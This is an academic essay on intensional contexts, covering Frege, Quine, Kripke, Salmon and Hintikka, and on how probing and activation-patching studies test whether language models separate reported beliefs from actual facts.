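# Intensional contexts and how language models separate embedded from actual content

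## What an intensional context is, and how to look for one in a neural network

An intensional context is a position in a sentence where the sentence's truth depends on more than what the words in that position refer to. Verbs of belief, desire, speech and search create such contexts, and so do phrases like "in the novel". Gottlob Frege raised the problem they pose in 1892, and W. V. Quine brought it into modern discussion in the 1950s, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege’s Problem*. Language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, constantly process these contexts because much of what people write reports what somebody thinks, wants, claims or imagines.

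In the text "Ann thinks the key is in the drawer. The key is in the safe," both sentences can be true. The clause "the key is in the drawer" is embedded content because it falls under the operator "thinks", and Ann is its holder, the person said to have the belief. The sentence "The key is in the safe" is actual content because it is asserted outright, under no such operator. Anyone who understands the text can say that the key is in the safe and that Ann would look for it in the drawer.

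The traditional terms for this are extension and intension. An expression's extension is what it picks out as things are, and a whole sentence's extension is its truth value. An expression's intension is the rule that determines what it picks out in each possible situation. Esipova, Theiler and Champollion (2020), in their course notes *Intensionality*, describe the intension of a sentence as what lets us determine, for any possible world, whether the sentence is true there. Since the key is in the safe, the extension of "the key is in the drawer" is the truth value "false". If the truth of the report about Ann depended only on that extension, replacing the clause with any other false one would keep the report true, and Ann would also think that the key is on the moon. So the report must depend on something finer than the extension.

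### Three marks of embedding

Under a verb like "thinks", two expressions that stand for the same thing may stop being interchangeable. Paul Kroeger's textbook on LibreTexts has a literary example. Charles Dickens was the author of *Oliver Twist*. Suppose, with some historical license, that the illustrator George Cruikshank claimed to be the author of *Oliver Twist*. Nobody should conclude that Cruikshank claimed to be Charles Dickens. A context that behaves this way is opaque. Ann's belief creates one too: the key may happen to be the oldest object in the house, but it doesn't follow that Ann thinks the oldest object in the house is in the drawer. (Some philosophers, following Nathan Salmon, hold that such swaps only seem to change the truth of the report.)

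A sentence with an intensional context may also be true even if the thing it mentions doesn't exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Transitive Verbs* cites Quine's example of wanting a sloop. If all I want is "mere relief from slooplessness", I want no particular sloop, and my wanting one wouldn't prove that any exist. Similarly, people can search for a fountain of eternal youth even if there isn't one, but they can stumble across one only if it exists.

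The most obvious mark of an intensional context, and the one that matters most for language models, is that the embedded clause need not be true. A sentence that reports Ann's belief about the drawer can be true even if her belief is false.

These marks do not always occur together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts "want" with "need". A thirsty man who thinks H2O is a rat poison may want water without wanting H2O, but he needs H2O whatever he believes. Yet "need" does not imply that the thing needed exists, since a team can need a better coach even if there isn't one. So a network that handles one mark may not handle the others.

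Verbs also differ on the third mark. "Know" is factive, which means that its use implies its clause is true, while "think" is non-factive and leaves this open. "Ann knows the key is in the drawer" therefore contradicts "The key is in the safe". Even "Ann doesn't know the key is in the drawer" normally conveys that the key is there, while "Ann doesn't think the key is in the drawer" does not. A competent reader therefore treats the clause as actual content after "know" but not after "think", although the two sentences look almost the same. Factive verbs are still opaque, since Lois Lane can know that Superman flies without knowing that Clark Kent does.

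A further complication is that one report can have two readings. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* takes from Quine, may mean that Ralph believes there are spies, or that there is a particular person whom Ralph believes to be one. In half-logical notation, where ∃x means "there is an x such that":

- Ralph believes: ∃x (x is a spy)
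- ∃x (Ralph believes that x is a spy)

The first is the de dicto reading, which reports the belief under the description given. The second is the de re reading, which reports a belief about a particular thing, however one describes it. Only the second would give the FBI a reason to investigate Ralph. The distinction also applies to descriptions. "Ann thinks the key to the safe is in the drawer" can be true de re if Ann is thinking of a particular brass key but doesn't know what it opens. In that case "the key to the safe" is the narrator's description, and only the rest is Ann's. A single clause can therefore contain both embedded and actual content, and a network that attributed every word after "thinks" to Ann would get such sentences wrong.

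A representation can contain every part of a sentence and still lose the distinction between embedded and actual content. Abstract Meaning Representation is a notation that turns sentences into graphs of events and participants. In *Intensionalizing Abstract Meaning Representations*, Williamson, Elliott and colleagues (2021) discuss its graph for "The boy believes that the girl is sick". The graph amounts to a list of facts joined by "and": there is a believing, a boy does it, its object is a sickness, and a girl has the sickness. If the whole list is true, each part of it is also true, so the graph implies that the girl is sick. They add a special link for the content of a belief. Content below that link holds in the situations that fit the boy's belief but need not hold in the actual one. Nobody built such a link into a language model by hand, so whether training produces anything with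 the same function is an empirical question.

The answer matters to people who oversee AI systems. A system that confuses embedded with actual content may act on a claim that somebody merely made or imagined. A tool that reads the system's internal states may also wrongly report a view the system attributes to someone else as the system's own. This second risk is directly relevant to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

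### What a transformer does with Ann's text

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, write the step at layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

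h′ = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h(ℓ) is the activations at layer ℓ, with one vector for each token. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the network computes weights over the tokens it can draw on and adds a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately and adds the result to it. The activation at a token is therefore a running sum of everything that earlier layers added at that position.

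In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at "drawer" cannot reflect that Ann is mistaken, because "safe" comes later. At most, it can reflect that this location is embedded under "thinks". The conflict between the two locations can appear only from "safe" onward. Anyone looking for embedding in a network therefore has to choose a token as well as a layer, and failing to find it in one place is little evidence that it is absent elsewhere.

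### What a probe can show, and what only an intervention can

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from a network's activations. It is usually linear and computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are learned from labeled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an early case similar to Ann's. Belinda Li and colleagues took a network that had processed sentences about a miniature world, such as "The key is in the chest", and trained probes to predict from its activations whether the chest contained the key.

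A truth direction is a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for one in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. They subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean activation for true ones to get θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻. A new statement's score is how far its activation lies along θ. In the two larger models, probes trained on comparisons of numbers sorted statements about Spanish vocabulary into true and false with more than 95% accuracy, which suggests that the probes had found something more general than a feature of arithmetic.

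But Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they could not distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". This is a serious gap for the study of embedding, because what people commonly believe is itself embedded content, held by the public. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also narrowed the general claim. It found that linear truth directions are reliable mainly where a model recalls facts, and that they change with the layer and with whether the prompt asks the model to assess correctness.

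A successful probe shows that someone can work out the property from the activations. It does not show that the network uses the property, and the probe may only be detecting the wording of the prompt. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would ask a question or act. They scored close to 1.0, where 0.5 is chance, but a baseline that saw only the words and a few other features of the prompt reached 0.93 to 0.99 on a Qwen model. Similarly, a probe trained to tell embedded clauses from unembedded ones may have learned only to detect the word "thinks". Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from the first one's. This guards against a probe so flexible that it can learn anything, but not against one that relies on a word that reveals the label.

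Better controls would not remove one difficulty. Chalmers argues that a system may represent a proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition, and that the difference matters greatly. If a probe for "the key is in the drawer" gives a high score on Ann's text, the score alone doesn't show whether the probe has found the model's own picture of the room or its picture of Ann's beliefs.

Researchers learn what information a network uses by changing its activations and measuring how the output changes. The standard method is activation patching, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains step by step. Researchers run the model on a source prompt such as "The Louvre is in" and save the activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace one activation with its saved counterpart. If the answer shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", the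 saved activation carried information about the landmark that the rest of the network uses. Repeating this across layers and positions shows where that information is located.

Marks and Tegmark began by asking a model to judge the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, while patching in activations from a run with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago". Patching had an effect at the city's name, at the point where the model gives its verdict, and at the end of the statement, including its period. They thought the model probably represented the statement's truth value in this last place, so they added the truth direction to the activations of false statements there. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model calls false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. With training data about cities, the direction from the difference of means scored 0.77 in the 13-billion-parameter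 model. The direction from logistic regression, a common way of fitting a probe, scored 0.13, even though the two probes classified the test statements about equally well.

The gap can be wider. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 prompts on which the model Minerva-7B suppressed the true answer. Removing the direction that a linear probe relied on restored the true answer in none of them, while removing the direction of the false answer restored it in 11.

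Patching also has limits. Copying an activation from a run that shows some behavior into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior, and copying in the opposite direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that neither result implies the other. A component may look unnecessary only because a backup takes over when it fails. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Patching between "Ann thinks the key is in the drawer" and "Ann thinks the key is in the cupboard" can locate where the network stores the key's location. To find what marks the clause as only Ann's belief, one would have to change the verb from "thinks" to "knows" and ask the model whether the key is in the drawer.

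### The bridging assumption

Semantic theories of belief reports describe how things must be for a sentence like "Ann thinks the key is in the drawer" to be true. They don't describe what goes on inside anyone who understands the sentence. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which a system can be explained, and *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) applies them to artificial systems. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and procedures it uses, and the third level covers the physical hardware. A semantic theory belongs to the computational level, while probes and patches provide evidence about the algorithmic level.

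A theory of such sentences predicts something about a network's activations only if we assume that a system that processes the sentences competently computes something like the structure the theory posits. Suppose a theory attaches to each clause a label for the situation it describes. Under this assumption, a competent network should carry some counterpart of the label in its activations, and altering the counterpart should alter the network's answers. Psycholinguists have a similar debate about surprisal, a measure of how unexpected a word is, which many use to explain why some words take longer to read. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) objects that a computational-level account needs explicit linking hypotheses between observable behavior and unobservable mechanisms.

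The assumption can easily be false. Different procedures can share the same truth conditions. To check that all the keys are in the safe, one can look for each key in turn, or one can count all the keys, count those in the safe, and compare the totals. A system that uses the first procedure has no counter, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that it doesn't understand "all". A model may also give the right answers without the competence they suggest. On Ann's text, it could answer correctly by naming the first location whenever the question contains "think" and the last one otherwise.

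A linear probe may also miss structure that is present. Quigley (2026) proves in *A vector logic for intensional formal semantics* that vectors can encode models built from possible situations. Most of the encoding is linear, but an operator such as "Ann thinks that" is not linear when Ann's beliefs leave two or more situations open. It then requires a sum followed by a yes-or-no decision. Transformer layers include nonlinear steps, so the theorem doesn't rule out such a computation in them, but a linear probe could fail to detect it. The proof doesn't establish whether trained networks encode situations this way.

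A failed search therefore counts against the theory and the bridging assumption taken together. A philosopher whose theory gets the truth conditions of belief reports right can accept the result, keep the theory, and reject the assumption.

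## The first view: embedded words change what they stand for

Logic normally lets us replace one name for a thing with another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this rule to Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly. Since Superman is Clark Kent, the rule implies that Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly. Most people reject this conclusion because Lois doesn't know that her coworker is Superman. Frege kept the rule but denied that it applies here, because he thought that words after "believes that" don't stand for what they normally do.

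### Frege, Quine and Kripke

Frege's argument begins with identity statements rather than belief reports. "The morning star is the morning star" is trivial, but "The morning star is the evening star" was an astronomical discovery, even though both names stand for Venus. If a name contributed only the thing it stands for, the two sentences would convey the same information. Frege therefore gave names a sense as well as a reference. As *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the reference is the object, while the sense is the "mode of presentation", which anyone sufficiently familiar with the language can grasp. The senses of the words in a sentence combine into the sense of the whole, which Frege called a thought.

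In ordinary speech, "Superman" refers to a man and a whole sentence refers to its truth value. Frege claimed that in indirect speech, words refer to what is normally their sense. In "Lois believes that Superman can fly", the name refers to a way of thinking about the man, and the clause refers to a thought. "Clark Kent" has a different sense, so it would refer to something else in this position, and the rule that lets us swap two names for the same thing doesn't apply. The theory also explains why a report of Ann's belief about the key can be true even if the belief is false. The report relates Ann to a thought, and its truth doesn't depend on whether that thought is true.

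The theory has trouble with "Lois believes that Superman can fly, and he can." If "Superman" refers to a sense, "he" should refer to it too, but senses can't fly. Donald Davidson objected in 1968 that it's hard to believe familiar words mean something different merely because they follow "believes that". Reports of beliefs about beliefs are also awkward for the theory. In "Jimmy believes that Lois believes that Superman can fly", the name seems to refer to the sense of a sense, and it's not obvious what that would be.

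Quine had little patience for senses. His 1956 paper "Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes" asks what we can say about the object of a belief when names for it are not interchangeable. Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes that he is a spy. Ralph has also seen a respectable man at the beach, and doesn't believe that he is one. Both are Bernard J. Ortcutt. If "Ralph believes that … is a spy" is opaque, its truth depends on how we describe Ortcutt, and we can't use it to say anything about Ortcutt himself. Quine's solution was to distinguish two relations:

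- Believes(Ralph, that the man in the brown hat is a spy)
- Believes(Ralph, being a spy, Ortcutt)

The first relates Ralph to a whole proposition and gives the de dicto reading. The second relates him to a property and a man and gives the de re reading, and any name for Ortcutt can fill its last place. Therefore only some positions after the verb in a report are opaque.

Saul Kripke's "A Puzzle about Belief" (1979) raised the possibility that substitution is not the source of the problem. Pierre grows up in France, hears about London, and sincerely says "Londres est jolie" ("London is pretty"). He later moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbors, without realizing that it is the city he heard about. He now sincerely says "London is not pretty", but he hasn't changed his mind about Londres. Kripke assumes only that people believe what they sincerely and reflectively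 say in a language they understand, and that a correct translation of a true sentence is true. Together these principles imply that Pierre believes that London is pretty and also believes that London is not pretty. Yet Pierre has made no mistake in logic, and the argument never substitutes one name for another within a language.

Kripke also gave a version with a single name. Peter learns that Paderewski was a pianist. He later hears of a Polish statesman called Paderewski and, doubting that politicians have musical talent, wrongly assumes that this was a different person. Peter seems to believe both that Paderewski had musical talent and that he did not. This is a problem for Frege, because if sense is what every competent speaker grasps, one name for one man should not have two senses for Peter.

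Peter has two guises, or two ways in which he is presented with the same man. Héctor-Neri Castañeda built a theory around guises in the 1960s and 1970s, and *Guises and Perspectives* (Colomina-Alminana, 2026) turns it into a formal logic. A guise g is a bundle of properties. Its closure κ(g) adds everything that follows from them, and a separate set 𝓘(g) contains the propositions that g is directed at. Two guises g and h can have the same closure but be directed at different propositions (𝓘(g) ≠ 𝓘(h)), so names remain interchangeable in plain statements but not in reports of thoughts. Peter's case also shows that guises depend on the holder's history and that the names alone don't determine them.

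### The case for saying that Lois believes Clark can fly

Nathan Salmon, in *Frege's Puzzle* (1986), and other philosophers known as Russellians hold that a name contributes only its bearer to what a sentence says, even after "believes". Since "Superman" and "Clark Kent" name the same man, "Superman can fly" and "Clark Kent can fly" express the same proposition on this view. Russellians therefore accept a conclusion that most people reject, that anyone who believes one believes the other.

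Salmon didn't deny that Lois thinks of this man in two ways. He analyzed belief with a three-place relation, BEL:

A believes p if and only if there is a guise x such that A grasps p under x and BEL(A, p, x).

Lois accepts the proposition that this man can fly when she thinks of him under her Superman guise. Accepting it under one guise is enough for belief, so "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is true. It sounds false because speakers usually choose words that the believer would accept, so the sentence misleadingly suggests that Lois would say "Clark Kent can fly". Similarly, "They had a child and got married" suggests that the child came first, but many philosophers think the sentence is true even if the wedding did.

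This view is more plausible than its conclusion suggests. It avoids the problem that pronouns pose for Frege's view, because "Superman" and "he" both refer to a man throughout. It also fits how people talk when the believer's own words don't matter. Someone who knows the secret can tell Clark, "Lois thinks you can fly," and nobody would object that Lois wouldn't put it that way.

Salmon's best argument is that substitution seems to fail even in cases where Frege's theory allows it. He imagined Sasha, who learns the words "ketchup" and "catsup" on separate occasions and takes them for two condiments. It sounds wrong to say that Sasha believes ketchup is catsup. But the two words are synonyms, so they have the same sense, and Frege's theory should allow the swap. If our intuition is wrong in this case, it may also be wrong in the Superman case.

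The main objection to Salmon's view is that we use belief reports to explain behavior. When Lois falls from a building, she calls for Superman and not for Clark, and saying that she doesn't believe Clark can fly seems to explain why. Salmon has to say that this explanation is literally false and that her guises explain her behavior. A Fregean will ask why the report's content should leave out the one thing that explains what she does. Both sides accept that Lois has two guises, but they disagree about whether the truth of the report depends on which one she uses.

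### What each view predicts about a network

Suppose a model reads: "Superman can fly, and Lois has seen him do it. She does not know that he is Clark Kent." A competent model should answer yes if we ask whether Clark Kent can fly and, like most people, no if we ask whether Lois thinks that Clark Kent can fly.

Given the bridging assumption, Frege's view predicts that the model has separate guises for Superman and Clark Kent, alongside whatever it represents about the man himself. These guises should affect its answers when the names appear under "thinks" and have no effect elsewhere. Researchers could test this by patching the Superman guise into the activations at "Clark Kent". The model's answer to whether Lois thinks Clark can fly should change to yes, while its answer to whether Clark can fly should stay the same.

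On the Russellian view, the two names should contribute the same content in both questions. The model's "no" should come from something else, perhaps what it has stored about Lois or a later step that selects an appropriate reply. Changing these should change the answer, but swapping the two names' contributions should not.

We can't decide between the views from the model's answers alone. People say that Lois doesn't think Clark can fly, and a language model learns from what people write, so a Russellian also expects it to answer no. Finding that the activations at the two names differ isn't enough either, because the names are different words and the model has to distinguish them to predict text.

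Peter's case would make a cleaner experiment. In a story about Peter, "Paderewski" is the same word whether he is thinking of the pianist or the statesman, so a difference in the activations could not come from spelling, though the experiment would still need to control for the surrounding words. Word order also matters. In "Superman, Lois believes, can fly", a model that processes text from left to right computes the activation at "Superman" before it gets to "believes", so any shift of the kind Frege described would have to happen at a later token.

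### Strong transparency and the test by Wu and colleagues

The most direct test of substitution in language models addresses a simpler question, whether the models distinguish opaque from transparent contexts at all. Wu, Merrill and colleagues reported it in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022). They call a language strongly transparent if each of its expressions has the same meaning in every context where it can occur. Let m(e) be the meaning of an expression e on its own, and m(e | l, r) its meaning with the text l on its left and r on its right. Strong transparency requires that m(e | l, r) = m(e) wherever e makes sense between l and r.

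This property matters because of a theorem that Merrill and others proved in 2021. They considered a learner that can check whether two expressions mean the same thing in a given context. If the language is strongly transparent, the learner can build representations that always show whether two expressions are equivalent. The theorem doesn't guarantee this for other languages, but it doesn't show that they are unlearnable either.

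English falls outside the guarantee if it has opaque contexts. A context with l on the left and r on the right is opaque if there are expressions e₁ and e₂ such that m(e₁) = m(e₂), but "l e₁ r" and "l e₂ r" differ in meaning. For Lois, l is "Lois Lane believes" and r is "is a hero". The proof also assumes that the language is compositional, which here means that some function f gives the meaning of the whole from the meanings that its three parts have in place. It takes five steps:

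1. Suppose that a language is compositional and strongly transparent, and that m(e₁) = m(e₂).
2. By compositionality, m(l e₁ r) = f(m(l | –, e₁ r), m(e₁ | l, r), m(r | l e₁, –)), where a dash marks an empty side.
3. By strong transparency, each part means in place what it means alone, so m(l e₁ r) = f(m(l), m(e₁), m(r)).
4. Since m(e₁) = m(e₂), this equals f(m(l), m(e₂), m(r)).
5. The reasoning in steps 2 and 3 also holds for e₂, so this equals m(l e₂ r).

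Exchanging e₁ and e₂ therefore never changes the meaning of the whole, and the language has no opaque contexts. So a compositional language with opaque contexts is not strongly transparent.

The proof doesn't settle the dispute between Frege and Salmon. Frege can accept the result, since he held that names change their reference after "believes". Salmon can deny that belief reports are opaque, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to them. One could also hold that "Superman" and "Clark Kent" differ in meaning everywhere. Wu and colleagues concede in a footnote that this view is possible, but they adopt a standard treatment in which words like "believes" switch the words after them from extensions to intensions.

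They then trained small models on an artificial language of logical formulas made from T (true), F (false), "and", "or" and "not". The training data contained equations between formulas with the same truth value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). This language is strongly transparent. They also made a version that is not, by keeping the grammar but giving negation a side effect. In that version, (¬T) turns every T in the part of the formula beside it into F, and (¬F) does the reverse. The formula ((¬T) ∨ T) is therefore true in the original language but false in the altered one, where the last T means F.

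They trained an autoregressive model, which reads from left to right and predicts the next token, and a masked model, which fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They tested each model in two ways. In one test, a probe used the model's representations of two new formulas to predict whether the formulas had the same truth value. In the direct test, the model itself completed an equation with T or F. Chance accuracy was 50% in both tests.

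| Model and test | Transparent language | Altered language |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, probe | 98.8% | 79.9% |
| Autoregressive, direct | 97.0% | 91.1% |
| Masked, probe | 50.1% | 49.5% |
| Masked, direct | 95.4% | 50.4% |

Losing transparency made the task harder, but the autoregressive model still evaluated 91.1% of the altered formulas correctly on average. Its accuracy varied widely with the form of the question. So it had learned a good deal about symbols whose meaning depends on context. The masked model answered correctly 95.4% of the time on the transparent language, yet the probe did no better than chance there. The model evidently had information that this probe couldn't detect, so a probe's failure doesn't show that a model lacks the information.

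Success also depended on whether the training data included trivial equations such as a = a. Without them, the autoregressive model's probe accuracy fell to chance even on the transparent language. Ordinary English rarely contains such equations, and Wu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason models have more trouble with opacity in English.

For English, they used GPT-2-XL, OpenAI's autoregressive model with 1.5 billion parameters, and BERT-large, Google's masked model with 340 million. They made pairs of sentences that differed only in whether they named or described the same thing. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" counted as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" did not, because she may not know that Gagarin went to space. They kept only facts that the model could complete correctly when prompted,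 so that ignorance of the fact would not explain a failure.

A probe classified these simple pairs with 100% accuracy for both models. But it could do so by checking for a verb like "wants", so the researchers added a distractor clause. Every sentence now contained both kinds of verb, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin." Replacing "Lao" left the pair equivalent, while replacing "Yuri Gagarin" did not. Accuracy fell to 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large. The probes labeled most pairs equivalent, and the one for GPT-2-XL correctly identified only 15.5% of the non-equivalent pairs.

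A second analysis compared the sentences' vectors without a probe. If a model represents opacity, the vectors should be more similar within equivalent pairs than within non-equivalent ones. The researchers found no significant difference in either model (p = 0.64 and p = 0.45 in a permutation test). They also retrained the models on labeled pairs. Accuracy stayed at chance with up to 10,000 examples but eventually came close to 100%, although the researchers note that the models may have found a more sophisticated shortcut.

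### How much the English result shows

Wu and colleagues concluded that neither model represented opacity adequately. Their distractor clauses were a good idea, and the results with those clauses show that perfect scores on simple pairs are very weak evidence that a model represents opacity. I doubt the chance-level scores are much better evidence that it doesn't.

The theorem gives no reason to expect transformers to fail here. It concerns languages whose expressions have one meaning in every context, and a learner that must give each expression one representation regardless of context. A transformer isn't restricted in this way, because its activation at "Superman" already depends on earlier words such as "Lois believes" and can differ when those words change. Even with a fixed representation of each name, a network could implement Frege's theory if that representation held both the name's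 reference and its sense, and a later step chose between them according to the verb.

The probe may also have missed information held at other tokens. For GPT-2-XL it used only the activation at the last token of each sentence, so it had to recover from two such vectors which clause had changed and which verb governed it. There is no particular reason to expect the model to gather all of this at the end of the sentence. In the logic experiments, a probe with access to every token raised the masked model's score on the transparent language from 50.1% to 63.8%, but the English experiments didn't use such a probe.

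A more basic problem is that the researchers labeled every swap under an attitude verb as a change of meaning, which ignores de re readings. If a woman wants to meet her neighbor Yuri and doesn't know that he has been to space, a narrator who knows his history can truthfully say that she wants to meet the first person in space. On this reading the pair is equivalent, and the probe's tendency to label it "equivalent" is not a mistake. Wu and colleagues write that people without training would probably call such pairs equivalent too, although people can learn the task fairly easily.

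People seem to prefer de dicto readings, but they don't rule out de re ones. Zhang and Davidson study how the two readings compete in *Interpreting referential noun phrases in belief reports*. Their earlier experiments suggested that English speakers accept de dicto readings more reliably than de re ones. A fair test would need a story that makes clear which reading is meant.

The choice of verbs also limits the result. The opaque verbs were "wants", "intends", "hopes", "begs", "preferred", "suggested" and "dislikes". "Believes" was not among them. The study therefore provides little evidence about belief reports, even in the two models it examined.

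### Two readings in RoBERTa

Kamath and Bradford tested for the two readings directly in *Does a neural model understand the de re / de dicto distinction?* (2023). They used a version of RoBERTa, a masked model from Meta, that other researchers had trained to work out what pronouns refer to. They gave it short texts such as "Mary believes that a dentist is singing. I met [pronoun]." If the first sentence means only that Mary believes some dentist is singing, there may be no dentist for the pronoun to refer to, so it should refer to Mary. If there is a particular dentist whom Mary has in mind, the pronoun can refer to either of them. Kamath and Bradford measured the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "a dentist".

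The experiment varied the verb and the word before the noun across more than a million texts. The verb was either intensional, like "believes", or perceptual, like "sees" in "Mary sees a dentist singing". The word before the noun was either "a" or "that". "That dentist" has to refer to a particular person, so it should allow only the de re reading, and the verb should then make little difference.

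As expected, intensional verbs raised the score for Mary relative to the dentist by 2.58 points on average, and "a" raised it by 2.89 points compared with "that". But the effect of the verb was no smaller with "that dentist" than with "a dentist" (it was 0.52 points larger, which was not a significant difference). The model seems to have learned two separate tendencies without learning that "that" should largely cancel the effect of the verb.

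The positive half of this result shows that a model from the same generation as BERT was less likely to treat a person as real when the sentence mentioned them under an intensional verb. The missing interaction is harder to interpret. Kamath and Bradford point out that they tested one model on a narrow range of sentences, and that the verb effect may reflect something special about perception. Their list of intensional verbs also includes "knows". If Mary knows that a dentist is singing, there is a dentist, so "knows" should not behave like "believes". Mixing factive and non-factive verbs could have obscured the pattern they were looking for.

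### What newer models add

The models in these two studies all date from 2018 or 2019, so their failures are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. No one appears to have published a repeat of either test on a model from 2025 or 2026.

Some informal tests come closer. *Reinterpreting 'the Company a Word Keeps'* (2024) reports that every model tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, accepted "Madrid" as a replacement for "the capital of Spain" in a sentence about what Maria thinks. The resulting sentence, "Maria thinks that Madrid was not always Madrid", doesn't mean what the original did. *LLMs' Understanding of Natural Language Revealed* (Saba, 2024) describes similar errors. If Mary taught her brother that 7 + 9 = 16, it doesn't follow that she taught him that 7 + 9 = √256, but the model accepted the inference.

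Saba concludes that neural networks are "purely extensional" and can't handle intensional contexts. A handful of examples can't support such a general claim, and some of the supposed errors are correct answers. In one, John knows Maria, who is a talented dancer, and the model infers that John knows a talented dancer. Saba objects that John may not know that she dances, but the inference is still valid because knowing a person is not an opaque relation.

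More recent work is related to the question but doesn't answer it. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) compares 18 ways of expressing a belief, so it varies the verb and not the name. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about other minds, includes false beliefs about what a thing is, such as mistaking an object for something it looks like. Such beliefs resemble Lois's mistake about Clark, but these items don't test whether two names are interchangeable in a report.

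Better evidence exists on a related question, whether a model treats two names for the same thing alike when nobody's belief is involved. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual questions in which only the subject's name changed. Pythia-12B, for example, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but gave "actor" for Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms. Small spelling changes had little effect, but aliases and abbreviations often changed whether the answer was correct. The effect appeared in every group of models, including GPT-4o-mini.

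This counts against a simple version of the Fregean prediction, in which guises make no difference outside attitude reports. In these questions, how the model encounters a person affects what it can recall about him. Like Lois, the model has information about a man under one name and fails to use it under another. This differs from representing Lois's ignorance while knowing that both names refer to the same man. But the names are not wholly separate, since Nishida and colleagues found that an entity's total frequency in the training data, across all its names, often helped to predict accuracy even after accounting for the frequency of the name in the question.

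The activations also suggest that different names for the same entity partly share their content. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, tested whether the vectors for mentions of one entity cluster apart from those for other entities. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, five models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 when the names varied. In Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 0.3 at the bottom layer to 0.81 at layer 8, so the model groups the vectors for an entity's different names as it processes them. The model did worse on names that look very different, such as Saski Baskonia and Taugrés, two names for the same basketball team.

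In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for the single neuron in Qwen2.5-7B that responded most strongly and consistently to prompts about each of 200 well-known entities. When they reversed the activity of the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's recall of facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123 on their scale, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. They also replaced names with "X" in questions that the model could answer and activated the matching neuron at that position. A correct answer then appeared among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a neuron for some other entity. In examples such as Obama, the FBI and Paris, most misspellings, abbreviations and translations led to the same neuron. Results were weaker and less consistent in other model families.

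A neuron that responds to a person under any name roughly matches the Russellian view of what a name contributes. But some of these neurons may respond to words. In the paper's list, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. Names as different as "Superman" and "Clark Kent" would be a harder test, and none of the prompts put a name under a verb like "believes". If those two names did share a neuron, the next experiment would be to tell the model that Lois doesn't know Clark is Superman, ask what she believes about Clark, and check whether that neuron still determines the answer.

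## The second view: beliefs and stories are sets of possible worlds

Frege's solution changes what the words after "believes" stand for. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed another in his 1962 book *Knowledge and Belief*, in which the words keep their meaning but we evaluate them in different situations. For Hintikka, Ann thinks the key is in the drawer if it is there in every situation that her beliefs leave open. Philosophers call these situations possible worlds. The world at which we evaluate a sentence is its world index, and on this view "Ann thinks that" shifts the index from the actual world to the worlds that fit Ann's beliefs.

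### Hintikka's clause

Potts (2022), in *Introduction to intensionality*, writes Dox(a, w) for the set of worlds consistent with everything that a person a believes at world w. Hintikka's clause is then:

"a believes p" is true at w if and only if Dox(a, w) ⊆ {w′ : p is true at w′}.

In words, p has to be true at every world compatible with what a believes at w. Suppose that only the key's location and the weather can vary. That gives four small worlds:

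| World | Key | Weather | Fits Ann's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ (actual) | safe | rain | no |
| w₂ | safe | dry | no |
| w₃ | drawer | rain | yes |
| w₄ | drawer | dry | yes |

Ann thinks the key is in the drawer and has no opinion about the weather, so Dox(Ann, w₁) = {w₃, w₄}. "The key is in the drawer" is true at both worlds. "Ann thinks the key is in the drawer" is therefore true at w₁, although the embedded clause is false there. "It is raining" is true at w₃ but false at w₄, so Ann believes neither that it is raining nor that it isn't.

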